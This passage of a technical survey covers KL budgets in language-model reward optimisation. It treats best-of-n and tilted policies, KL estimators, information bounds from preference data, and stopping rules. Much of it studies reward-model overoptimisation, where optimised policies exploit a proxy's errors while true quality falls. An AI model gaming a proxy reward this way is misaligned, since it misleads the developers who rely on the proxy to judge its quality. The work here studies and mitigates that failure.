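In the earlier example with Gaussian rewards, half the prompts have a reward standard deviation of 1 and half have 3. With an average budget of K nats per prompt, giving every prompt the same KL yields an average gain of 2√(2K), while the best division yields √5·√(2K), or about 2.24√(2K). Equal division therefore loses 11% of the attainable gain and needs 25% more KL to match the best division.

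The comparison with parallel sources fails for prompts whose responses vary little in reward. Under reverse water-filling, a source with low variance gets no rate, because the first nat allocated to it would reduce the error only slightly. Reward, however, rises with the square root of KL near π₀, so the first small amount of KL on a prompt raises reward by a large amount per nat. Every prompt whose responses differ in reward should therefore receive some KL. A prompt stops benefiting from more KL once the policy always gives a top-scoring response.

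Best-of-n normally uses the same n for every prompt, so by the usual formula the KL is also the same for every prompt. In the example, n = 100 gives an average gain of 5.0 across the two groups at 3.6 nats. Using n = 4 on the prompts with little spread and n = 1,800 on the others raises the average gain to 5.6 at almost the same average KL. But it also takes an average of about 900 samples per prompt instead of 100, so the division of KL that gives the most reward can be an inefficient use of computing time.

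Monteiro Paes and colleagues use one λ for all prompts in their frontier, so best-of-n should fall visibly below it when reward spreads differ greatly between prompts. Best-of-n stayed close to the frontier, which suggests that the spreads in their two datasets were fairly similar, at least where the limit on sample size didn't itself make the two curves close.

### Measuring the KL

Comparisons between methods also depend on how researchers measure KL. For best-of-n, most treat the upper bound ln n − (n − 1)/n as the exact value. Beirami and colleagues point out that the resulting published curves make best-of-n look less efficient than it is. Correcting these curves would widen best-of-n's lead over reinforcement learning.

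Beirami's team found the formula inaccurate even at n of about 20 when the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model answered questions like "What is the capital of France?". They propose an estimate that uses ε, the probability that π₀ gives to the chosen response:

(1 − ε)ⁿ · [ln n + (n − 1) ln(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + [1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ] · ln([1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ]/ε).

When ε is tiny, this estimate is close to the usual formula. When nε is large, it approaches ln(1/ε), the KL of a policy that always gives the chosen response. For n = 20 and ε = 0.5, the estimate is 0.69 nats, compared with 2.05 from the formula. The team conjectures that the estimate is never too low on average, and tens of thousands of random numerical tests support this. The estimate can vary widely between draws if the highest-scoring responses are rare. Monteiro Paes and colleagues used it for their best-of-n curves.

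The usual estimate of a trained model's KL, an average of sampled log ratios, is correct on average but noisy, and it can be negative. Amini and colleagues tested it on a GPT-2 model tuned to write positive reviews, whose KL was 6.76 nats. With one response to each of 512 prompts, the estimate had a standard deviation of 0.16 nats, which implies about 3.6 nats for a single response. This is close to the theoretical value for a tilted policy with Gaussian rewards, √(2K), which is 3.7 nats here. An estimate from 64 responses would have a standard error of about 0.45 nats.

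Their improved estimate keeps the sampled text but calculates the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions at every position. The sum of these values is never negative, and its standard deviation in the same test was 0.11 nats. The model already computes the probability of every possible next token, so the estimate requires little extra computation.

The estimate that GRPO uses did much worse in this test, with an average of 6.28 and a standard deviation of 2.54. Its extra term, π₀/π − 1, averages zero in theory, but only because it is very large for a few responses that have become very unlikely under π. A sample that misses these responses gives an estimate up to one nat too low. Amini's team attributes the low average to numerical instability, and Liu's team warns of severe bias and infinite variance when the two distributions have different tails.

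### When KL is a common scale

The frontier at K nats is a ceiling on the proxy reward of every policy with that KL, however it was produced, so in this sense KL is comparable across all methods. As a measure of how much optimisation has occurred, KL is comparable only among methods that have little idle KL and divide KL among prompts in similar ways. Best-of-n, threshold sampling and exact tilting meet the first condition. KL may also be comparable across runs of one training algorithm if their idle KL grows consistently. This would explain why Gao and colleagues found clean trends within each method but advise against using KL to compare methods.

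Gao's team found that the results for reinforcement learning and best-of-n matched more closely when they plotted gold reward against proxy reward. Reinforcement learning still needed a larger increase in proxy reward than best-of-n at first to reach the same gold reward, but it later peaked at a higher gold reward.

Proxy reward can also be expressed in nats, as the least KL needed to achieve it. Suppose rewards are Gaussian, and a trained model has gained two standard deviations at a KL of 10 nats. Best-of-30 gains about the same at 2.4 nats. The trained model's total KL is four times as large, but a tilted policy could match either gain with about 2 nats. This converted figure is better for comparing progress on the proxy reward, though total KL is a better guide to how much else may have changed, including behaviour that people care about and the proxy ignores.

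## How preference data limits the useful budget

Developers train a proxy reward on a limited number of comparisons, and the fewer they have, the less information the proxy provides about rare responses. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the useful KL budget grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M, so the best attainable gold reward grows only with √(ln M).

### A model of selection from comparisons

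The model has a large fixed collection of possible responses. Each has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A response is a candidate answer to a given prompt with probability p, regardless of its reward. Feedback carries over between prompts better when p is higher, because a label on a response is useful for every prompt that has it as a candidate.

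The developer chooses M pairs of responses before knowing any rewards or the prompt, and each label records which response in a pair has the higher gold reward. The reference policy can depend on the prompt and on which pairs the developer chose, but not on the rewards, so its expected reward is μ. The tuned policy's response can depend on the labels and the prompt in any way, so an upper limit on its gain over μ holds however the developer fits the reward model.

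### Two ceilings on the gain

For any such policy with an average KL of at most K, the gain is at most

σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The root law for Gaussian rewards gives the limit from K, and counting responses gives the limit from M. M pairs contain at most 2M different responses, and a prompt admits 2pM of these on average. A response that appears in no pair has an expected reward of μ whatever the labels are, so choosing it yields no expected gain. The expected gain therefore can't exceed the average of Z, where Z is the largest amount by which the reward of any admitted response in the pairs exceeds μ, or zero if none does.

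To bound the average of Z, take any t > 0. The quantity exp(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of exp(t(R − μ)) over the compared responses that the prompt admits, where R is each response's gold reward. Each term in the sum averages exp(t²σ²/2), so the average of exp(tZ) is at most (1 + 2pM)·exp(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms gives

E[Z] ≤ ln(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2,

and choosing the best t gives σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

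This argument would hold even if labellers reported the exact gold reward of every response they saw, which is much more information than real comparisons provide. Noise in the labels therefore can't raise the ceiling.

### Selection bias and information

Aouad's team traces the square root to work on a different problem. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, consider an analyst who calculates many statistics from one dataset and reports whichever looks most interesting. The reported value tends to be too high, because the analyst partly selects for lucky noise. If each statistic is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ, the average bias is at most

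σ√(2I),

where I is the mutual information between the analyst's choice and the values of the statistics.

The proof resembles the derivation of the reward–KL frontier. If statistic i's expected value is Δ higher given that the analyst chose it, then the KL divergence of its conditional distribution from its original one is at least Δ²/(2σ²) nats. The average of these divergences over the analyst's choices is at most I, which gives the bound.

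Both of Aouad's ceilings become limits on the same mutual information if statistics are replaced with responses and noise with gold reward. The information a response carries about the rewards is at most its average KL from π₀, by the decomposition used earlier for feedback. It is also at most the logarithm of the number of options. If all the uncompared responses count as one option, there are at most 1 + 2pM options on average, so the number of comparisons enters through a logarithm. A dataset of 300,000 binary labels could hold 300,000 bits, but one response can carry only as many as it takes to pick out one candidate.

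Information doesn't always produce a gain. In one of Russo and Zou's examples, the analyst uses the value of one statistic to decide which of the others to report. The choice carries nearly as much information as possible, but if the statistics are independent there is no bias, because the choice doesn't depend on the value of the statistic reported. Idle KL similarly leaves reward unchanged. When the analyst instead reports the largest of m independent normal values, the information is ln m and the bound becomes tight as m grows. For m = 1,000, the bound is 3.7σ and the true average is 3.2σ.

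The same inequality, applied to the proxy's errors instead of the gold rewards, limits the growth in the average overestimate to at most s√(2K), where s is the sub-Gaussian parameter of the errors under π₀.

Russo and Zou also propose an information budget, which the analyst sets in advance from the size of the dataset and the acceptable bias. Each query uses some of the budget, and the analyst stops when it runs out. Adding noise to the answers makes the budget last longer. In their Gaussian example, the error after k queries grows as k^(1/4) with noise but can grow as √k without it.

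*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that, in fairly general conditions, about exp(KL) samples from one distribution are necessary and sufficient to estimate an average under another. Estimating an average under a policy 8.7 nats from π₀ would therefore take about 6,000 samples from π₀. These samples have known values, though, which are more informative than comparisons.

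### What M comparisons can guarantee

To show that the ceiling has the right form, Aouad and colleagues construct a case in which the gain is at least

cσ√(min{K, ln(p√(2M))}),

where c is a small positive constant and p√(2M) must be at least 4. They select about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which takes at most M comparisons and reveals the complete ranking. When a prompt arrives, the reference policy chooses uniformly among the ranked responses it admits.

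The tuned policy draws a random subset of those responses and picks the highest-ranked. If the subset has at most e^K members, the KL is at most K. This is essentially best-of-n without repeats, and its gain is the expected maximum of as many normal rewards as the subset has members. If the budget is below ln 2 nats, the subset can't have even two members, so the policy instead draws a pair and picks the better response with probability (1 + √K)/2. Its gain is then σ√(K/π), with π ≈ 3.14, which still grows as the square root of K.

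In this construction, each response's proxy reward is its expected gold reward given all the labels. Maximising the proxy reward within the budget must do at least as well as the subset rule.

A similar result holds when labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. The developer ranks responses by the fraction of comparisons each one wins, and the noise averages out as the number of opponents grows. The paper's bound on the reward lost to noise is extremely loose, allowing a loss of more than 30,000σ with 300,000 comparisons and a noise scale equal to σ. But each response then has 773 opponents, enough to estimate its reward from its win rate to within roughly 0.1σ, so the actual loss should be tiny.

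### How precisely the bounds fix a budget

Suppose p = 0.01 and M = 300,000. A prompt admits about 6,000 of the compared responses, so the ceiling stops rising at ln 6,001, or 8.7 nats, where it is 4.2σ. The construction ranks only 774 responses, of which a prompt admits about eight, so its guarantee stops rising at ln 7.75, or 2.05 nats. The paper doesn't give a value for c, but its proof supports about 0.06, which makes the guaranteed gain 0.08σ. The construction's average gain is much larger, at 1.4σ, because that is the average gain from taking the best of about eight normal rewards.

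The paper recommends a budget that grows like ln(pM). For this example, the bounds leave everything between 2.05 and 8.7 nats open. By the usual formula, that range runs from best-of-20 to best-of-16,000. The levels also depend heavily on p, which nobody has measured for real prompts:

| p | Ceiling stops rising (nats) | Ceiling on gain | Guarantee stops rising (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.3 | 5.2σ | 6.65 |
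| 0.1 | 11.0 | 4.7σ | 4.35 |
| 0.01 | 8.7 | 4.2σ | 2.05 |
| 0.001 | 6.4 | 3.6σ | No guarantee |

Aouad and colleagues describe the upper and lower bounds as within a factor of √2 of each other. That factor is the limit as M and K grow with p fixed. At p = 0.01 and M = 300,000, even the large-sample formulas for the two bounds differ by a factor of 2.1.

The rule is therefore more useful for scaling a budget than for setting one. If a developer has already found a good budget and then collects ten times as much similar data, the rule gives an increase of about 2.3 nats. In the example with p = 0.01, this raises the ceiling only from 4.2σ to 4.7σ.

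The theorem also doesn't show that exceeding the budget is harmful. Its proxy is the averaged kind described earlier, which rules out overoptimisation, so extra KL is useless but not harmful once the policy has used all the information in the labels. The paper's warning about overoptimisation depends on proxies that are less well calibrated.

The reference policy in the construction is unusually convenient because it samples only from responses that the developer has ranked. If it sampled uniformly from ten million admitted responses instead, moving all the probability to the best of the eight ranked ones would require 16 nats for the same 1.4σ gain. The upper bound applies to every reference policy that does not depend on the reward, but the lower bound shows only that a favourable one exists.

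### The experiment

Aouad's team tested the growth with M using the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3-Nemotron as the gold model and Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as proxies. The reference policy, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, about a third of which concerned coding. Splitting each prompt's responses into 300 separate pairs gave 300,000 comparisons. The team increased M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, keeping 300 comparisons per prompt.

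They evaluated each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For best-of-n, they tried values of n up to 8,192 and recorded the highest average gold reward at any n. They then fitted a + b·f(M) to these peaks for ten versions of the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy:

| f(M) | R² |
|---|---|
| √(ln M) | 0.992 |
| ln M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The peaks clearly grow much more slowly than any of the usual powers of M, but the evidence that they grow as √(ln M) is weaker. For this proxy, the difference between √(ln M) and ln M was not statistically significant. The two are hard to distinguish because √(ln M) is nearly linear in ln M over this range, deviating from a straight line by at most 4% of its total rise.

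For the two larger proxies trained on exact labels, √(ln M) fit significantly better than ln M under both best-of-n and exponential tilting. The overall fit was slightly worse for the largest proxy, with an R² of 0.972 for best-of-n. When the two smaller proxies were trained instead on Bradley–Terry labels, which reversed 33.6% of the preferences, R² fell to between 0.947 and 0.963. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, ln M then fit slightly better than √(ln M).

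The good fits don't confirm the theorem's mechanism. Each training response appeared in only one pair. If rewards were independent, winning that comparison would raise a response's expected gold reward by 0.56σ, and adding more pairs could not raise the gain above that. Even this gain would be unavailable in the evaluation, because the prompts were new and the proxy had not seen their responses. The measured growth must therefore come from the proxy learning features that responses share, which independent rewards rule out.

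The curve also can't separate the effect of more labels from the effects of more varied prompts and longer training, because the number of prompts and updates grew with M. Each update used 600 comparisons from two prompts, and training made one pass through the data. The smallest dataset gave one update on two prompts, while the largest gave 500 updates on 1,000 prompts. The curve therefore can't show what would happen if a developer collected more comparisons on the same prompts.

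The gold rewards weren't Gaussian either. The team selected four prompts without looking at rewards, and all four distributions had longer lower tails, with skewness from −0.75 to −0.22. The growth pattern may hold even when rewards aren't Gaussian, or the fits may be too insensitive to detect the effect.

For choosing a budget, the most important limitation is that the experiment tested the height of the peak, not the KL at which it occurred. The team used gold rewards to find the best n separately for each M, which a developer can't normally do. If p stayed the same, the peak would move outwards by about 6.2 nats under the rule ln(pM) as M grows from 600 to 300,000. The team did not fit such a relationship, and they left tests with human labels and trained policies to future work.

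### Starting from the proxy's error

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, take the reward model as given and measure its average squared error, ε², on responses from π₀. They compare any method of choosing responses with a better policy π*, and define the coverage C as the average of π*/π₀ over responses from π*. This is one plus the χ² divergence. Whatever method a developer uses, there are rewards for which it falls short of π* by at least

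¼√(C·ε²).

A policy K nats from π₀ has a coverage of at least e^K, and for a Gaussian tilt the coverage is e^(2K). With a typical error of 0.01 on a scale of 0 to 1, the minimum shortfall for a Gaussian tilt is 0.02 at 2 nats and 0.14 at 4 nats.

This also leads to a logarithmic budget. If the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/M, as it does in many simple statistical models, C can grow in proportion to M for the same shortfall. For Gaussian tilts, K can then grow as ½ ln M. The argument doesn't need independent rewards, but it requires knowing how fast the error falls, and it concerns the worst case.

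Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n can get worse once n passes a critical value. In their tests on grade-school mathematics problems, accuracy rose and then fell as n increased.

### Feedback about a vast space of outcomes

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* uses a selection model close to Aouad's to ask how much information a proxy must contain to be safe. An agent knows its environment, faces no KL limit and maximises a proxy fixed in advance. The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which the agent could bring it about, averaged over possible environments. If no outcome has an attainability above a, the information the proxy must contain about the true reward is at least

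(1/a) · KL(V†‖v).

Here V† is the lowest expected reward that counts as safe, v is slightly above the expected reward from optimising an arbitrary goal, and the KL divergence is between two coin flips whose probabilities of heads are V† and v. If V† = 0.5, v = 0.001 and a is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.8 million nats, or about four million bits. A binary label carries at most one bit, so this would take at least about four million comparisons.

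The factor 1/a arises because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be attainable, so the proxy must rank enough safe outcomes for at least one to be available. Aouad's p has the same effect. Under Aouad's ceiling, a gain of 3σ requires about 4,500 comparisons when p = 0.01 and 45 million when p = 10⁻⁶.

Both results assume that rewards are independent across outcomes or responses, so feedback about one doesn't help in judging another. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* relaxes this assumption by sorting outcomes into groups with identical rewards, so the relevant attainability is that of the whole group. The paper argues that this may not help, because similar outcomes may all be attainable in the same environments and unattainable in the others. That is less plausible for ordinary language-model responses, because nearly every prompt allows some response that is clear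 and polite. A group defined by such qualities therefore has an attainability close to one, which makes the factor 1/a close to one as well.

### Feedback as a channel of limited capacity

More comparisons help only if labellers can express what they value. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) models feedback as a two-stage channel in which a person's values lead to an internal judgement, and the judgement leads to a label. The channel's capacity C is the smaller of the amounts of information the two stages can carry, averaged over contexts.

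Suppose there are N equally likely things the person might want, and any response that suits one of them is wrong for the others. Cao uses Fano's inequality, a standard limit on guessing from incomplete information, to show that the error rate is at least

1 − (C + ln 2)/ln N.

With 1,024 possibilities and a capacity of two bits, at least 70% of responses are wrong. Reducing the error rate to 10% requires at least eight bits. The formula doesn't include the number of labels, so Cao concludes that collecting more labels can't overcome the limit.

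That conclusion assumes that each label concerns a new target, as in the theorem, where the learner sees one signal about each thing the person wants. If several independent labels concern the same target, their information can add up, and five labels of two bits each would reduce the bound to zero. Aouad's comparisons do share a target, because they all concern one fixed set of gold rewards. More labels don't remove the limit if every labeller makes the same mistake in judgement, because each new label repeats the mistake. Aouad's experiment can't reveal such mistakes, because the gold model used to produce the labels also defines the right answers.

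## Choosing how much KL to spend

The number of comparisons behind a reward model suggests how fast a KL budget should grow as labelling continues, but not where it should start. Developers have several rules for choosing an operating point, and each requires different knowledge:

| Rule | What a developer must know |
|---|---|
| Fix the KL price λ | The scale of the proxy reward |
| Fix the KL budget K | A sensible number of nats for the task and response length |
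| Stop at the gold peak | The gold reward at several points along the curve |
| Stop at a price per nat | The slope of the gold reward, and what a nat of KL costs |
| Read K off an estimated frontier | Proxy scores for many responses from π₀, and a proxy reward to aim for |
| Aim for a fixed proxy reward | The proxy reward at which the gold reward peaks |

### Fixing λ or fixing K

Fixing λ is easiest, because λ is a single constant in the training objective. But the same λ can have very different effects on different models. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) calculates these effects for responses that are either right or wrong. To reach a 90% success rate, λ must be 0.23 if π₀ is right 10% of the time, and 0.45 if it is right half the time.

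A fixed K has the same problem. One nat lifts the weaker model from 10% to 69%, while the stronger one needs only 0.69 nats to be right every time. Dymetman finds it clearer to choose the success rate q and derive the price from it:

λ = 1 / [ln(q/(1 − q)) + ln((1 − p)/p)],

where p is the success rate of π₀. A developer can estimate p by checking a batch of responses from π₀.

A budget does have the advantage of making runs comparable. Ziegler and colleagues held KL at a target by adjusting λ during training. At each step they calculated the relative error

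e = (KL − K)/K, clipped to lie between −0.2 and 0.2,

and then multiplied λ by 1 + 0.1e. If the target is 10 nats and the policy is at 11, λ rises by 1%. If the policy is at 30, the clipping limits the rise to 2%, so doubling λ takes 35 steps. Apart from the clipping, this is the update that Strano's team used to train VAEs at a target rate.

The KL targets were 10 nats for continuing a story in a positive tone and 6 nats for vivid description. The continuations were only 24 tokens long, so 10 nats is 0.42 nats per token, about eight times the rate for a 200-token response with the same KL. Labellers judged only the style of the continuations, so the team relied on the KL penalty to keep them coherent and on topic.

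Because K is a target rather than a ceiling, the controller keeps lowering λ while KL is below K, even when more KL can't raise the reward. A model that is right half the time needs at most 0.69 nats to become right every time, so with a target of one nat, the controller would lower λ until training had added 0.31 nats of KL that don't improve the reward.

A KL budget can also apply to a single update. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) reweights a batch of sampled solutions in proportion to the exponential of their rewards. It uses bisection to find the reweighting strength that puts the weighted batch at a fixed KL from the unweighted one. If a few solutions score far above the rest, the weights concentrate on them quickly, so the budget requires a gentler reweighting, which stops those few from dominating the update.

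That budget limits the KL from the current policy, but not the total KL from π₀. With Gaussian rewards, ten exact tilts of 0.1 nats each, all in the same direction, put the policy 10 nats from where it started, because the square roots of the KL divergences add.

### Stopping at the peak or at a price

Neither λ nor K depends on the gold reward. With gold measurements at several values of KL, a developer can fit a curve and stop at its peak. Take Gao's best-of-n formula with α = 1 and β = 0.2:

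R = √K − 0.2K.

The gold gain peaks at 1.25, when K is 6.25 nats and n is about 1,400. Just before the peak, though, extra KL buys almost nothing. A developer may prefer to stop when the next nat would add less than some amount c of gold reward. The slope of the curve is α/(2√K) − β, and setting it equal to c gives

K = α² / [4(β + c)²].

With c = 0.05, the stopping point is 4 nats, where n is about 147 and the gold gain is 1.20. The developer gets 96% of the peak gain with 64% of the KL and about a tenth of the samples needed to reach the peak.

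The price rule is the same as the peak rule with β raised by c, so a price also protects against underestimating β. The next table assumes that the true β is 0.2 and shows what happens when a developer works from a wrong estimate:

| Estimated β | Peak rule stops at (nats) | True gain there | Price rule stops at (nats) | True gain there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 25.0 | 0 | 11.1 | 1.11 |
| 0.15 | 11.1 | 1.11 | 6.25 | 1.25 |
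| 0.20 | 6.25 | 1.25 | 4.0 | 1.20 |
| 0.25 | 4.0 | 1.20 | 2.8 | 1.11 |
| 0.30 | 2.8 | 1.11 | 2.0 | 1.02 |

Under the peak rule, underestimating β loses more reward than overestimating it. If the estimate is half the true value, the peak rule loses the whole gain, while the price rule keeps 89% of the peak gain. If the estimate is 50% too high, the peak rule keeps 89% and the price rule keeps 82%. A developer who is unsure of β therefore has a reason to use the price rule, even with no other reason to limit KL.

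The per-nat penalty helps even more with the reinforcement learning formula. In the earlier example with α = 1 and β = 0.4, lowering β by 10% moved the peak from 20 nats to 35. With a penalty of 0.05 per nat, the optimum is 5.9 nats, and the same change in β moves it only to 7.6. At β = 0.4, stopping at 5.9 nats instead of the peak reduces the gain from 1.79 to 1.57.

Each extra nat of KL mostly takes computing time in best-of-n, but in a trained model it may lead to lost abilities. Lambert's *Regularization* describes experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which KL on the new task predicted how much a model forgot of its earlier tasks, with an R² of 0.96. A developer could measure that loss per nat, decide how much gold reward the lost abilities are worth, and require each extra nat to add at least that much gold reward. The experiments measured KL in the opposite order, KL(π₀‖π),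 so their figures don't transfer directly.

The price c is not λ. The KL price λ is the slope of the proxy reward, whereas c is the slope of the gold reward. For a tilted policy the two are easy to relate. As 1/λ increases, the gold reward rises at a rate equal to its covariance with the proxy reward, and KL rises at 1/λ times the variance of the proxy reward. Dividing one by the other gives

gold reward per nat = λ × (slope of gold reward on proxy reward),

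where the slope comes from a regression over the tilted policy's own responses. In the example, suppose that proxy scores are normal under π₀ with a standard deviation of one. At 4 nats λ is 0.35 and the regression slope is 0.14, which multiply to 0.05. At the peak λ is still 0.28, but the slope is zero. Setting λ itself to 0.05 would allow 200 nats, far past the 25 nats at which the whole gain has gone.

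This relation also gives a test that doesn't require fitting α and β. A developer can draw pairs of responses to the same prompt from the current policy and ask labellers which is better. In this example, labellers prefer the response the proxy scores higher about half the time at the peak. The test is only approximate if training has changed the policy in ways other than tilting.

### Estimating the frontier before training

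The covariance result of Monteiro Paes and colleagues lets a developer estimate the reward–KL frontier from π₀ alone. For each prompt, the steps are:

1. Draw n responses from π₀ and score each one with the reward model.
2. Choose λ and give response i a weight wᵢ proportional to exp(rᵢ/λ), scaled so that the weights sum to one.
3. Estimate the tilted policy's reward as Σ wᵢrᵢ, and subtract the plain average of the scores to get the gain.
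4. Estimate its KL as Σ wᵢ ln(n·wᵢ).
5. Repeat for other values of λ, then average the results over prompts.

The paper's formula for the KL estimate, Σ wᵢrᵢ/λ minus the logarithm of the average of exp(rᵢ/λ), gives the same number. The curve shows the minimum KL, in nats, needed to reach a given proxy reward. A trained model's KL will usually be higher because it includes idle KL.

The estimates need more samples when λ is small. Suppose scores are normally distributed and n is 10,000. At 2 nats, the tilted policy's average score is two standard deviations above the mean, and about 228 of the samples score higher than that. At 4 nats the number is about 23, at 6 nats it is about 3, and at 8 nats there are usually none. Half of the tilted policy's probability lies above its average, so when λ is small and few samples score that high, the estimate tends to be too low. The paper leaves better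 estimators to future work.

Ziegler and colleagues used the same reweighting in 2019, with a sentiment classifier as a known reward and a 124-million-parameter policy. After two million training samples, their policies were well below the estimated frontier, but longer training closed most of the gap. Some of the shortfall in later reinforcement learning runs may therefore come from stopping early. Reward kept rising at larger KL, where the team couldn't draw enough samples to estimate the frontier.

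A developer who has gold scores gᵢ for the sampled responses can also use the weights to estimate the gold reward of the policy tilted by the proxy, as Σ wᵢgᵢ. This could show the gold curve and its peak before any training. Most of the weight goes to responses with high proxy scores, so those are the ones worth labelling. In the worked example, only about two of 10,000 samples score above the tilted policy's average at the 6.25-nat peak, compared with 23 at the 4-nat stopping point. The price rule is easier to apply here than the peak rule because there is more data around its stopping point.

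### Finding the peak without a gold curve

Locating the gold peak requires evidence from outside the proxy, because proxy scores and KL alone cannot determine it. The earlier example had two gold rewards, averaging 0.8s and 0.8s − 0.1(s² − 1) at proxy score s. The proxy scores, tilted policies and KL are the same for both, but only the second gold reward has a peak. Lambert notes that a training run can look healthy while other evaluations decline.

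Human labels are the most direct evidence, but the curve is so flat near its peak that locating the peak takes many labels. Suppose the gold reward is in log-odds, and responses from two policies always differ by exactly the gap between the policies' average gold rewards. In the worked example, labellers would prefer the policy at 6.25 nats to the one at 4 nats 51.2% of the time. Separating that from 50% by two standard errors takes about 6,400 comparisons. Showing that 11.1 nats is worse than 6.25 takes about 830, and showing that 25 nats is worse takes a dozen or so. A small number of labels can therefore catch serious overoptimisation, but fine-tuning the stopping point takes thousands and gains little, because the gold reward barely changes near the peak.

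A stronger judge, such as a larger reward model or a language model, makes the labels cheaper, but it can detect only the errors it doesn't share with the proxy. Optimisation favours responses that exploit the proxy's errors. If both models reward long answers, the judge's score will keep rising after the true reward has peaked. It makes sense to check the judge against human labels on responses from late in training, not only on those from π₀.

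*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) uses several reward models instead of one. Models trained on the same comparisons give similar scores where the data constrain them, but their scores can diverge elsewhere. Growing divergence on the policy's responses therefore suggests that the policy has moved away from the kinds of responses the data cover. A developer could also train the policy against some of the models and stop when the others' scores level off, although the models may share mistakes, as in Bai's check with two reward models.

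*InfoRM* (2024) proposes an indicator of overoptimisation calculated from the reward model's internal code. It adds an information bottleneck, a penalty on the information in this code, so that the code keeps what matters for preferences and drops the rest. The paper reports that the indicator worked on a wide range of datasets, but a developer still needs some gold measurements to learn what level of the indicator means that quality has begun to fall.

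### Methods that tune the stopping point

Khalaf and colleagues turn gold measurements into a stopping point with an algorithm called HedgeTune. It takes a set of responses with both proxy and gold scores and replaces each proxy score with its rank u, from 0 to 1. For best-of-n, the expected gold reward stops rising with n when

∫ g(u) · (1 + n ln u) · u^(n−1) du = 0,

where g(u) is the gold reward at rank u and the integral runs from 0 to 1. The algorithm solves this for n with a standard root-finding method such as bisection.

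Suppose, for example, that g(u) = u − ½u¹⁹, which rises until about the 88th percentile and then falls. The best n is close to 8. Best-of-8 has an average gold reward of 0.74, compared with 0.48 for a single draw and 0.57 for best-of-100.

The method relies on the gold reward having only one turning point. In the earlier example of a reward model with a rare glitch, a root-finder could return the bottom of a dip instead of a peak.

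Khalaf's team also tuned soft best-of-n, which draws n responses and picks one at random, favouring higher proxy scores. A temperature setting controls how strongly it favours them, so a developer can draw many responses without always taking the top one. In a synthetic test, the team collected 60,000 responses to one prompt and made higher proxy scores mean lower gold rewards only among the top-scoring 5%. From about n = 50, tuned soft best-of-n earned roughly 10% more gold reward than ordinary best-of-n.

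In a more realistic test, the proxies were reward models with 44 million parameters, trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons. Some were trained with a quarter of the labels wrong. When the gold reward rose and then fell, the tuned methods stopped at or near the peak. The best choice was to leave π₀ unchanged when the proxy conflicted with the gold reward from the start. The gold scores came from a reward model that had rated 12,600 responses for each prompt, far more than people could label, though the team notes that an ordinary search over settings can find a good operating point from preference data.

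In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) fix the proxy reward instead of KL. They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations using two rewards, one for overlap with the wording of a reference reply and one for matching its intent, such as asking a question. They used an average of other text-quality measures in place of the gold reward. When they trained on either reward alone, this average rose and then fell, and they call the reward level at which the average peaked the "proxy point". When they trained on both rewards together, the best pair of reward levels differed from the two separate proxy points.

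Their most successful method minimises KL subject to both rewards hitting their proxy points. During training, it raises the weight on a reward that is below its target and lowers the weight on one that is above. This reverses the budget problem, in which the developer fixes the KL and maximises the reward. The new objective penalises idle KL, which a fixed KL budget allows.

The method beat ordinary PPO with fixed weights, even though the team had chosen those weights from ten earlier runs. It was also more stable when training ran three times as long. Raising the targets by 10% pushed the policy past the useful range of the rewards, and lowering them by 10% sped up early progress but worsened the final score.

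Finding proxy points normally takes several training runs. To save computation, Moskovitz and colleagues also tried adjusting the targets during a single run, using a gradient-free search and occasional checks against the gold measure. This approach did well with much less total training, although it sometimes settled on a local maximum. They warn that the range of workable targets was small, so the search may have started close to a good answer.

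A reward target may also transfer between optimisation methods better than a KL target, since Gao and colleagues' gold reward curves matched more closely when plotted against proxy reward than against KL. But a reward target is specific to one reward model, so a developer who retrains the model has to find the target again. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) followed the procedure with a single learned reward model, first training without a KL penalty to see where the gold model's score peaked.

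The standard guarantee for constrained training covers the average of the policies seen during training, not the final policy, which is the one a developer would use. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) presents a modified algorithm whose final policy provably converges.

All these methods reduce the number of gold-reward measurements a developer must make, but they all still require some.

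### Current practice

Most developers don't use any of these stopping rules. Lambert's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* describes a move from Ziegler's controller to a small fixed λ, and then to no KL penalty in many recipes for reasoning models. The widely used training library TRL has deleted its adaptive controller. Another library, open-instruct, uses a fixed coefficient of 0.05.

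Developers have dropped the KL penalty mainly in training on verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer or runs tests on the code. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system for reasoning models, scores an answer 1 if it is correct and −1 otherwise. It omits the penalty on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point. According to Lambert, the developers of GLM-5 removed the penalty to speed up improvement, and the Kimi models from K2 to K3 use neither a penalty nor a reference policy.

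In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained models to carry out long tasks in a computer terminal. Lambert reports that a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe in their tests but lowered the reward, so they set the penalty to zero in the final recipe. The resulting 9-billion-parameter model solved 33% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, outperforming much larger models from earlier work.

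These recipes still limit how far the policy moves, but they measure that distance from the copy of the model that generates responses, not from π₀. A second copy learns from those responses, and the two can drift apart over a long task. The Tmax recipe excludes any token whose probability differs too much between the copies. Like a KL budget for each update, this limits the size of each step but not the total distance from π₀.

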